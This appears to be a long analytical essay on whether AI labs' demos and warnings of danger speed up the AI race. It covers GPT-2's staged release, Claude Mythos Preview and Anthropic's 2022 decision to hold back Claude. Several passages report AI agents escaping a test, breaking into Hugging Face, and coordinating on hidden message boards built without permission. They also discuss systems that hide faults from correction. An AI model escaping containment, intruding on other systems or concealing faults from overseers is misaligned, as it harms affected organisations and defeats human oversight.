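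Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic* in 2024 that ChatGPT "woke regulators up" to the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophically risky. He cites Amodei, who warned the Senate in July 2023 that systems able to cause large-scale destruction could exist as soon as 2025. Perrigo's account fits the timing, but not all regulation followed from ChatGPT, since the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

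Several safety measures followed in 2023. In July seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. In November 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration about the risks of AI at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models. Governments probably would not have done all this within a year if AI had remained a specialist subject.

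### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky did not deny that hype raises awareness, but he feared that it gives people "a skewed picture". Some of the main risks are hard to understand and take seriously. He wrote on Cold Takes that people more easily conclude that AI is "powerful and scary" and that people like themselves should therefore be the ones to build it. On this view, a government that has just learned what AI can do may try to win the race before trying to make it safer.

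The record since 2022 partly supports him. The United States tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China in October 2023, alongside its new safety measures. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration titled its AI plan that July "Winning the Race". In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test, Trump said his administration was looking at controls. He also did not want to restrict the companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China", as The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* reports. When lab leaders called for slower progress that September, he rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*.

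In the United States, awareness led to both kinds of measure, but the safety measures have been weaker. The commitments of 2023 were voluntary, Biden's order lasted about 15 months, and the review of Astra was also voluntary. Publicity only partly explains the measures aimed at China. The United States first imposed the chip limits in early October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so at least part of the government already saw AI as a contest.

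Labs have also encouraged officials to believe that the United States has to win in AI. Perrigo reports that Amodei and Clark built closer ties with the government after 2022 and urged the country to stay ahead, especially of China. At a forum in the Capitol, Clark said it would be "a chronically stupid thing" to underestimate China and asked the government to invest in computing infrastructure. Amodei said the country also needed reasonable safeguards. Officials who decided they had to win were therefore following advice from a lab known for caution, as well as drawing their own conclusions from ChatGPT.

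After AlphaGo's matches, South Korea and China announced plans to build up their own AI industries, as one would expect from Karnofsky's reply. The response to ChatGPT included many more safety measures. One possible reason is that a Go match shows only how strong a program is, whereas millions of people who used ChatGPT could also see it invent facts. Another is that officials listened to well-known experts who were warning about AI in 2023. If so, the warnings did much of the good that people attribute to ChatGPT, though ChatGPT probably helped the experts get a hearing.

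Karnofsky also doubted that seeing AI misbehave would teach people much, because companies can fix misbehaviour in ways that are "illusory". Suppose a chatbot insults its users, and the company trains it to be polite. The complaints stop, but nobody has learned whether a more capable model would deceive its makers. Karnofsky points out on Cold Takes that to sell its models, a lab needs them to behave as users intend, but that this may not be enough to address the risks he worries about most.

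Kokotajlo helps explain why an apparent fix could be dangerous. He distinguishes failures by whether the system tries to stop people from noticing and correcting the fault. Ordinary users can find many faults that a system does not hide, but they are unlikely to find one that a highly capable system is hiding, and a long record of trouble-free use could make them trust it too much. This is a serious weakness in the case for iterative deployment, since lessons from today's visible faults may not apply to the most dangerous ones later.

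OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports both sides. The company found abnormal behaviour that its earlier evaluations had missed in an internal model built for long tasks. It suspended the model and built a system to monitor its work from start to finish, according to 민. The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* reports that Altman wrote on 2 September that the company had been "sprinting on safety priorities" over the summer. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for more safety and security work. The summer's repairs had evidently not been enough, which is roughly what Karnofsky feared. But OpenAI did not treat them as final, and visible failures had made it harder for the company or the government to claim that all was well.

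### How much of the benefit needs a spectacle

Neither OpenAI nor Kokotajlo cites an experiment comparing what people learn from a demo with what they learn from a written report. The cases suggest that the difference depends on the audience.

Safety researchers need test results, access to the model and a description of its failures. A polished film adds almost nothing to these. Officials deciding whether to allow a release need much the same information, along with staff who can interpret it. Plain disclosure should give both groups nearly all the benefit.

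Disclosure reaches the wider public less well, because few people read technical reports. In its November 2026 proposal, OpenAI promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) notes that OpenAI made the promise even though the figures are commercially sensitive. A specialist could use them to see whether progress was speeding up, but most voters would not know what a fall in perplexity meant for their jobs or their safety.

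But outsiders can also explain a capability to the public. Journalists did this for most Americans in 2023, when few had used ChatGPT, and Senator Blumenthal did it for the Senate with an AI clone of his own voice. A lab that publishes clear results and lets outsiders try its models can therefore leave most demonstrations to them, and they have less reason than the lab to hide the failures.

Outsiders can't demonstrate a model that a lab has not released, and a short film will reach people who would never read an article about test scores. A lab that has found an unfamiliar and dangerous capability may have good reason to make one, especially if people need to act before the release. The film could still attract investors, as an accurate report can. By the break-even calculation above, the earlier warning would have to be worth more than the time lost to the extra investment. The warning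 is worth little if viewers learn only that the system is powerful.

What a lab chooses to show therefore matters at least as much as how many people see it. Reports of the Washington demonstration mention Astra's coordinated agents and its promise in mathematics. Officials considering controls on such systems would have learned more from watching the abnormal behaviour that led OpenAI to suspend its internal model and hearing why the company's tests missed it.

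## Warnings of danger as a form of publicity

A lab that calls its new model dangerous also tells people the model is powerful. It can do this without letting anybody use the model, so withholding a model may bring as much attention as releasing one. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics called both announcements marketing.

### GPT-2 in 2019

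On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that had learned from 8 million web pages to write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full model. OpenAI warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abusive posts and spam. It released a paper and a much smaller version instead.

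OpenAI was fairly modest about what GPT-2 could do. It wrote that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, did badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. It disclosed in a footnote that staff had picked the published samples by hand. In the same post, which ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, the company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

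The press coverage was less modest, and many headlines announced an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, according to The Next Web. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that some news outlets also got to try a demo. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that nobody he knew in the field had seen the large model, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". OpenAI said it had never claimed to know GPT-2 was dangerous, only that it could not be sure it was safe. But its email had discussed the risks of text generators in general alongside the news of this one model, which made the misunderstanding easy.

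OpenAI then released the model in steps. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| Date | Size of the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, presents staged release as the company's choice from the beginning. But in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the plan changed in May. Brundage is right that the release was gradual, but OpenAI seems to have decided on the later steps as it went along.

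OpenAI used the time to have outsiders study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size one 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

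By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. That month *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated it using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They put their model online, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. Another full-size copy, described in *Addendum*, performed significantly worse than the original. OpenAI's caution kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. Cohen thought even that delay had done harm, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they produce.

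The lack of known misuse does not prove that the warning was insincere. OpenAI had said it was uncertain, and other researchers criticized it for the delay. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later compared the decision to a stock trade, where one can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes the comparison and notes that by then anyone could train a model of that class for around $20. The fear of automated propaganda made more sense for later models than for GPT-2.

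The warning brought OpenAI attention. MIT Technology Review wrote that it had "catapulted" the lab into the public eye. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt at a thoughtful release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had staged the release of a similar model, Grover, so he was objecting to the publicity, not the caution. It is much less clear whether the attention brought in money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI later that year, but Altman's private demos may explain that deal better than the headlines do.

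### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later cofounded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In a few weeks Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about and that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. The company claimed to have found some in every major operating system and web browser. It attributed the model's skill at finding them to its general ability to understand and change complex software.

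Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Finds Thousands of Zero-Day Flaws Across Major Systems* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in credits for using the model.

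Glasswing was also a way of selling the model. Anthropic set a price for participants of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what it charged that summer for Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. Several of the partners were among the largest potential customers for AI. Anthropic bore much of the early cost through the credits, but software companies often give important customers a free trial.

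Opinion on the announcement divided quickly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified. Parmy Olson was more suspicious in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. She called the evidence unsettling, but pointed to the "slick video" that came with the warning and to Anthropic's hopes for a share listing. She compared the episode with GPT-2, after which, she wrote, nothing happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. She conceded that outsiders could hardly judge how far Anthropic was exaggerating without access to the model.

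Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did have access. It tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. This result is evidence for Anthropic's warning beyond its promotional film, although it does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company, because nobody was defending the simulated network. Claims about software flaws are also easier to check than OpenAI's fears about fake news were, because developers can confirm each flaw when they repair it.

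Others acted on the warning. In April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger to their systems. OpenAI offered vetted security workers a version of its model with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks, and in September it released Astra to businesses first, on much the same reasoning as Glasswing. The meeting with the banks is the kind of response one would hope a useful warning would produce. OpenAI's response is harder to classify, since it helped defenders but also put a second lab in competition to sell them its most capable models.

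### The calls to slow down

In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed a preliminary, confidential application to sell shares to the public. (The section "Rules for when and how to announce results" covers the resulting legal limits on what they may say.) That same month, Daily Sabah reports, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for pausing the most advanced AI development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. Both labs were then releasing new models every four to six weeks.

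The warnings became stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

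Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first measure, which a company can take alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company committed to slowing down on its own.

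Critics suspected these warnings of serving the companies' interests, but they disagreed about how.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks that AI labs warn of danger to advertise how powerful their technology is. He told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack belonged to a public relations campaign that began with GPT-2. Through that campaign, he argued, OpenAI explicitly called the technology dangerous while implying that it is "powerful and worthy of large investments, and privileged regulatory status".

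Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he calls the warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that AI will soon replace every worker, for instance, accepts and spreads the industry's most flattering claim about its product. Seymour applies the term to people inside the labs. He adds that fear gives each lab a reason to keep building, because it can say that less careful rivals will otherwise get there first. According to a summary in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he also believes that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as pressure on wages, fraud, and the water and energy that data centres use.

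Gary Marcus told Daily Sabah that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash against AI. His explanation differs from Thickstun's view that the labs want to look powerful, because it implies they want to look responsible.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in pursuit of regulatory capture, meaning rules that a company can meet more easily than its competitors can. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or spending on training (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). Such exemptions protect a start-up only while it stays small, so a company trying to catch up with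 Anthropic would have to comply as soon as it got close.

If Sacks is right, the warnings would help bring in rules that keep out competitors. That would leave fewer labs in the race, and in Gan's model fewer labs race more slowly. If Thickstun is right, the warnings would impress investors and bring in more money and perhaps more labs, which would speed up AI development. One could object to both effects, but the warnings should worry Karnofsky less if Sacks is right.

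### Whether the warnings are sincere

People often confuse three questions about a warning: whether the speaker believes it, whether it is true, and whether it brings in money. The labs' defenders have their best evidence on the first question.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. His proposals of September 2026 are much the same. The AI researcher David Krueger similarly told Canadian parliamentarians, in remarks published on openparliament.ca, that concern about extinction goes back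 decades and that calling it a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

Some people have also warned of danger at their own expense. Alexander notes that Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and that Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. In a post quoted by Cal Newport, Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. If he is right, senior employees really do have the fears that executives express to outsiders.

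Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, so evidence of their sincerity does not weaken his argument. It counts against Sacks and Marcus, who allege a hidden motive, but it does not disprove their claim, because a person can hold a belief for years and still choose to repeat it when it is most useful.

A company's conduct is a better guide to its sincerity than its executives' essays, and here the record is mixed. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and lost time against its rivals. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told readers on X to compare what technology companies say with what they pay their lobbyists to do, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. OpenAI may have objected to the details of those bills, but a company that thinks its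 own industry is moving dangerously fast should be able to name an audit law it would accept.

### Whether the warnings are true

Alexander's other main argument is that experts with no stake in the labs are just as worried as the people who work there. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

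This is good evidence that the labs did not invent the concern. It also weakens a complaint by the linguist Emily Bender and the science writer Philip Ball in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Ball himself mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in a 2014 book. Bender makes a narrower and fairer complaint that journalists treat people inside the industry as the natural experts and dismiss its critics as sceptics. But neither a survey nor the views of two famous people can establish how likely extinction is, because the researchers are forecasting an event with no precedent.

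Seymour disputes the theory behind the forecast, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He says researchers speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could lead the system to deceive or kill people. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI had connected the systems to tools and relaxed their restrictions for a test, and the systems did what OpenAI had set them up to do.

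He may be right about the inner life of language models, but a system that reliably acts as though it were pursuing an aim can do the same damage whether or not it wants anything. OpenAI also did not set its agents up to attack another company. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes some 1,200 of them coordinating on hidden message boards they had built without permission, and lists further break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thought it felt more than halfway to a full takeover by AI. That is her impression, but the events are well documented. A day after Seymour's article, Jacobin published Leigh Phillips's reply to the charge of criti-hype, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which argues that the left should confront these dangers through unions and regulation instead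 of dismissing them.

It helps to judge each warning separately, since the quality of one person's warnings can vary. Amodei's company warned in April that AI could find dangerous software flaws, and outside tests supported this. In January he had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Olson found little sign of that by April, and cited a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment in the previous three years. The survey does not refute Amodei's forecast, because the period it covers had barely begun, but there was much less evidence for this warning than for the one about software.

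### Whether the warnings bring in money

A sincere and true warning can still attract investment, as any accurate announcement can. A bank that believes Mythos Preview can find flaws in its software has good reason to buy access before criminals get something similar, and it would stop paying if the model found none.

Of the three questions, only whether warnings bring in money matters directly to Karnofsky's argument, and the evidence on it is the weakest. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that the labs were warning of danger while raising money on a historic scale. Anthropic fits that description. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, a month after the Mythos announcement, and Kahn cites a report that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, up from $47 billion in May. But the same report attributes part of this growth to strong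 demand for its coding tools, and hardly anyone could buy Mythos Preview in those months. A company whose products were improving this fast would probably have attracted investors without warning of extinction.

Companies that give no such warnings also do well. DeepSeek moved share prices around the world with a cheap model and a technical report. LeCun says there is nothing to fear, and his company still reached its valuation. These cases show that a lab can raise money without warnings, but not whether warnings help labs that give them.

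Olson suggests that warnings can work as publicity because admitting weaknesses can make a speaker more persuasive. Psychologists have found this effect since the 1940s, especially when the audience is educated or sceptical. An executive who tells the Senate that AI could "go quite wrong" may therefore seem more trustworthy when he talks about its benefits. This is plausible, but those studies are about changing people's opinions, so they are weak evidence about decisions to invest billions of dollars after months of examining a company's accounts. Saying that a product may be too powerful is also an odd way to admit a weakness, because it implies that the product is very capable.

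The founding of OpenAI in 2015 is the clearest case of fear bringing in a competitor, and it predates all of these. Seymour points out that worry about dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding the lab, as a counterweight to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Elon Musk, one of its early backers, warned that AI could make humanity extinct. Alexander is right that the long history of such warnings shows they are not meant as a sales pitch, but a sincere warning still helped to create a lab that went on to launch ChatGPT and set off much of the competition Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

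Other evidence suggests that warnings cost the industry money. Alexander's third argument is that a plot to profit from them would be "incredibly dumb", and a complaint from the investor Gavin Baker, a critic of Anthropic, unintentionally supports him. Baker said in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI, and that this was feeding opposition to new data centres and making business harder for everyone. Amodei doubted that warnings were the main cause and blamed a broader loss of trust. Politicians also respond to warnings. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, US lawmakers moved to require a "kill switch" that would let the government turn off AI systems.

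Both effects could occur at once, because AI customers and people who live near data centres are mostly different groups. A warning might persuade a company to buy an AI service and persuade residents to block the data centre needed to run it. Whether AI advances faster or slower depends on which effect is larger, and nobody in the dispute has offered a measurement of either.

An experiment could help show whether warnings of danger work as publicity. Researchers could give professional investors or corporate buyers the same accurate account of a new model's abilities, add a warning of danger for half of them, and compare what each group would pay. The effect might well differ between a specific warning about software flaws and a general one about extinction, since only the first shows a buyer what the product is good for.

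## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022 is a well-documented case of a lab giving up publicity because it feared starting a race. Anthropic held the model back quietly and explained the decision in writing only after OpenAI had launched a similar product. When it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, by contrast, it announced the decision in a promotional film.

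In 2022 Anthropic was a start-up of roughly 50 people, founded the year before by former OpenAI staff. Perrigo reports that its team was in awe of the new chatbot and that Dario Amodei knew releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune. He chose to keep testing it internally. Anthropic says it trained the model in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo says training ended that summer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

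Amodei had been wary of publicity long before he ran a company. A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima describes an argument in early 2016 at a San Francisco group house where he and Holden Karnofsky lived. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views to the public, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Amodei and Karnofsky therefore shared a view close to the advice against hype seven years before Karnofsky published it. Anthropic's restraint shows that a lab can follow such advice, but not that leaders who don't already believe it can be persuaded.

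### What Anthropic said about papers and demonstrations

In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capability research, meaning work that makes AI better at any sort of task, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)", where frontier capabilities are those of the most capable models. As an example, it said it had first used Claude for safety research, and had begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

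This covers both the papers and the demos that Karnofsky wanted labs to cut back, though the wording is loose. An outsider could notice if Anthropic began to publish capability research regularly, but would struggle to show that it had not been thoughtful enough about a demo.

Anthropic's publication policy also allowed research with commercial value. The company published methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, including training on human feedback. It acknowledged a debate over whether such training "really" counted as safety research, since the training also makes models more useful to customers, but argued that it did.

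Anthropic restricted what it published and sold but planned to keep building large models. The essay argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If future models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In Gan's model, most of the benefit of one lab's restraint comes from slower research at that lab, and the 2022 decision did not require Anthropic to slow its research.

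The essay's remarks about the pace of progress suggest that Anthropic delayed Claude to prevent a race, but the essay does not say so directly. Amodei gave that reason explicitly in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, according to NDTV.

### Whether the world gained a few months

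Amodei told Perrigo in 2024, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In the 2026 podcast he said "probably the world gained a few months".

The arithmetic is plausible if Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. In that case, the rush would have begun three months sooner if Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August 2022, or six months sooner if it had done so at the end of May.

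But Claude might have attracted much less attention. The models behind ChatGPT had caused no such rush when only programmers could use them. Anthropic, a little-known company with 50 staff, might have offered Claude only to a few businesses, in which case holding it back would have done the world little good.

Claude may also have influenced OpenAI without being released. In an online discussion of Anthropic's essay, one commenter gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because somebody there had seen or heard about a demo of Claude. The commenter offered no evidence.

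Reuters has since found support for a narrower version. In a June 2026 story, which The Indian Express ran as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, four unnamed people say that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 and that Sam Altman ordered staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. One recalled being told "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

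Some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman was separately developing a chat interface. The rumour would therefore explain only the timing of the chatbot's launch.

The four people spoke more than three years after the events, when both companies were preparing to sell shares and competing over their reputations. Still, their account fits the dates, and a two-week rush would help explain why many OpenAI employees did not notice the launch. Their account is much better evidence than the forum comment, though no document or named witness confirms it.

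If the account is right, one can compare what happened with three alternatives. Their dates are guesses, and all three assume that whichever company launched first would have set off the same rush.

| What Anthropic does | When the rush begins | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Releases Claude at the end of August 2022 | End of August 2022 | Three months earlier |
| Holds Claude back, but OpenAI hears of it (what happened) | 30 November 2022 | |
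| Holds Claude back, and OpenAI hears nothing | March 2023 | Three to four months later |
| Never trains Claude | March 2023 | Three to four months later |

Amodei compares holding Claude back with releasing it. On that comparison, the decision still gained time despite the rumour, though less than complete secrecy might have. Someone who asks whether Anthropic should have built Claude at all will instead compare what happened with the last row, and may conclude that the company brought the rush forward by about as much as its restraint delayed it. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only Amodei's concerns the value of withholding a model that already exists.

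In the same online discussion, another commenter defended Anthropic by ranking a lab's options by how much each speeds up AI, from least to most: not building a system, building it in complete secrecy, building it and letting competitors find out, showing it off in public demos, and releasing it with hype. Anthropic's conduct in 2022 falls in the middle of this ranking. The commenter argued that Anthropic deserves credit for avoiding the last two options and that OpenAI is responsible for its own decision to launch.

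Delaying the rush by three months also did not necessarily delay powerful AI by three months. If, as Paul Christiano assumes, delaying the visibility of progress delays progress itself by half as long, powerful AI would arrive a month and a half later. The world would have had three more quiet months before ChatGPT, but the public and governments would have had a month and a half less to see what was coming. Anthropic could use the quiet months to study Claude, but hardly anyone outside the labs knew there was anything new to prepare for.

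### What the decision cost Anthropic

Perrigo wrote that holding Claude back "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", but he did not explain how he reached that estimate. Amodei has given no figure. In the podcast, he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, until it released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025. The delay may have left Anthropic worth much less than it would have been with ChatGPT's users, but it did not keep the company out of the leading group of AI labs.

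The estimates of the cost to Anthropic and the benefit to the world both assume that Claude would have been a success like ChatGPT. Only a success on that scale could have earned Anthropic billions, and it would also have set off the rush. If Claude would have gone largely unnoticed, holding it back cost Anthropic little and did the world little good. Amodei has an interest in believing that it would have succeeded, because that makes the sacrifice both larger and more useful.

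The delay also earned Anthropic some trust. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and her colleagues published a paper through CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on how governments and companies can credibly reveal their intentions. One way is a costly signal, an action requiring a sacrifice that someone insincere would be unlikely to make. The paper gave the delay of Claude as an example and contrasted it with the launch of ChatGPT, a comparison that reportedly displeased Altman. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more than other lab leaders because he had held Claude back. Such a reputation can help a lab recruit people who worry about AI, and several of Anthropic's first employees and funders came from effective altruism, a movement where that worry is common.

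Anthropic's early funding probably made it easier to hold Claude back in 2022. Its backers included Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, and the cryptocurrency firm FTX, which invested $500 million. A lab that needed sales to pay for its next model would have found it harder to wait.

### Why the restraint ended

Perrigo writes that Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if neither had. Labs are in a similar position if each gains by releasing first but all lose from a race.

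The comparison to the prisoner's dilemma is imperfect, because the prisoners choose without knowing what the other has done. Anthropic could watch its rivals and release Claude as soon as one of them released a similar model. That made restraint less risky, but any one rival could end the delay.

Suppose that each of n rivals has the same chance q of launching a similar product in any given month, and that they decide independently. The average wait until the first launch is then

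1 / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) months

If each rival has a 10% chance of launching in any given month, an invented figure, the average wait is 10 months with one rival, 5.3 months with two and 2.4 months with five. Amodei recalled that "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were in 2022. More companies can build such a model now, so a lab that holds one back should expect a shorter delay. The delay is shorter still if rivals launch sooner when they hear rumours, as OpenAI apparently did.

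Amodei described Anthropic's reasoning after ChatGPT as "Okay, the arms race has kicked off. So now we can release our model". He is right that ChatGPT had already shown investors and rivals that people wanted a good chatbot, which weakened the case for holding Claude back. But releasing Claude could still speed up the race, because another strong competitor gives every lab more reason to hurry, as it does in Gan's model.

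Anthropic could have kept waiting, but the longer it waited, the harder it would have been to fund the advanced models it believed it needed for its safety research. Almost any lab with Anthropic's aims could reason the same way, so this kind of restraint can delay the start of a race but is unlikely to last once a rival has launched.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Some people thought Anthropic's restraint would continue after the first release. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's early funders, reportedly believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern recalled coming away from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, with a similar impression. He thought Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell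 only second-best ones and catch up only after somebody else released something better. Anthropic's releases seemed to fit this description for more than a year, since Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3. Perrigo writes that it was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, outperforming GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. People who had expected Anthropic to stay behind accused it of breaking a promise. Some also argued that the company had gained money and staff from the impression that it would hold back, and so should have announced any change of plan.

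Whether Anthropic broke a promise by releasing Claude 3 depends on which of its statements count. Anthropic published some of them, but others are known only from people's recollections of private conversations.

| Statement | Evidence | Did it rule out releasing Claude 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic generally does not publish capability research | Its essay of March 2023 | No, because a lab can sell a model without publishing its methods |
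| It aims to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities | Its essay of March 2023 | No, though it suggests caution |
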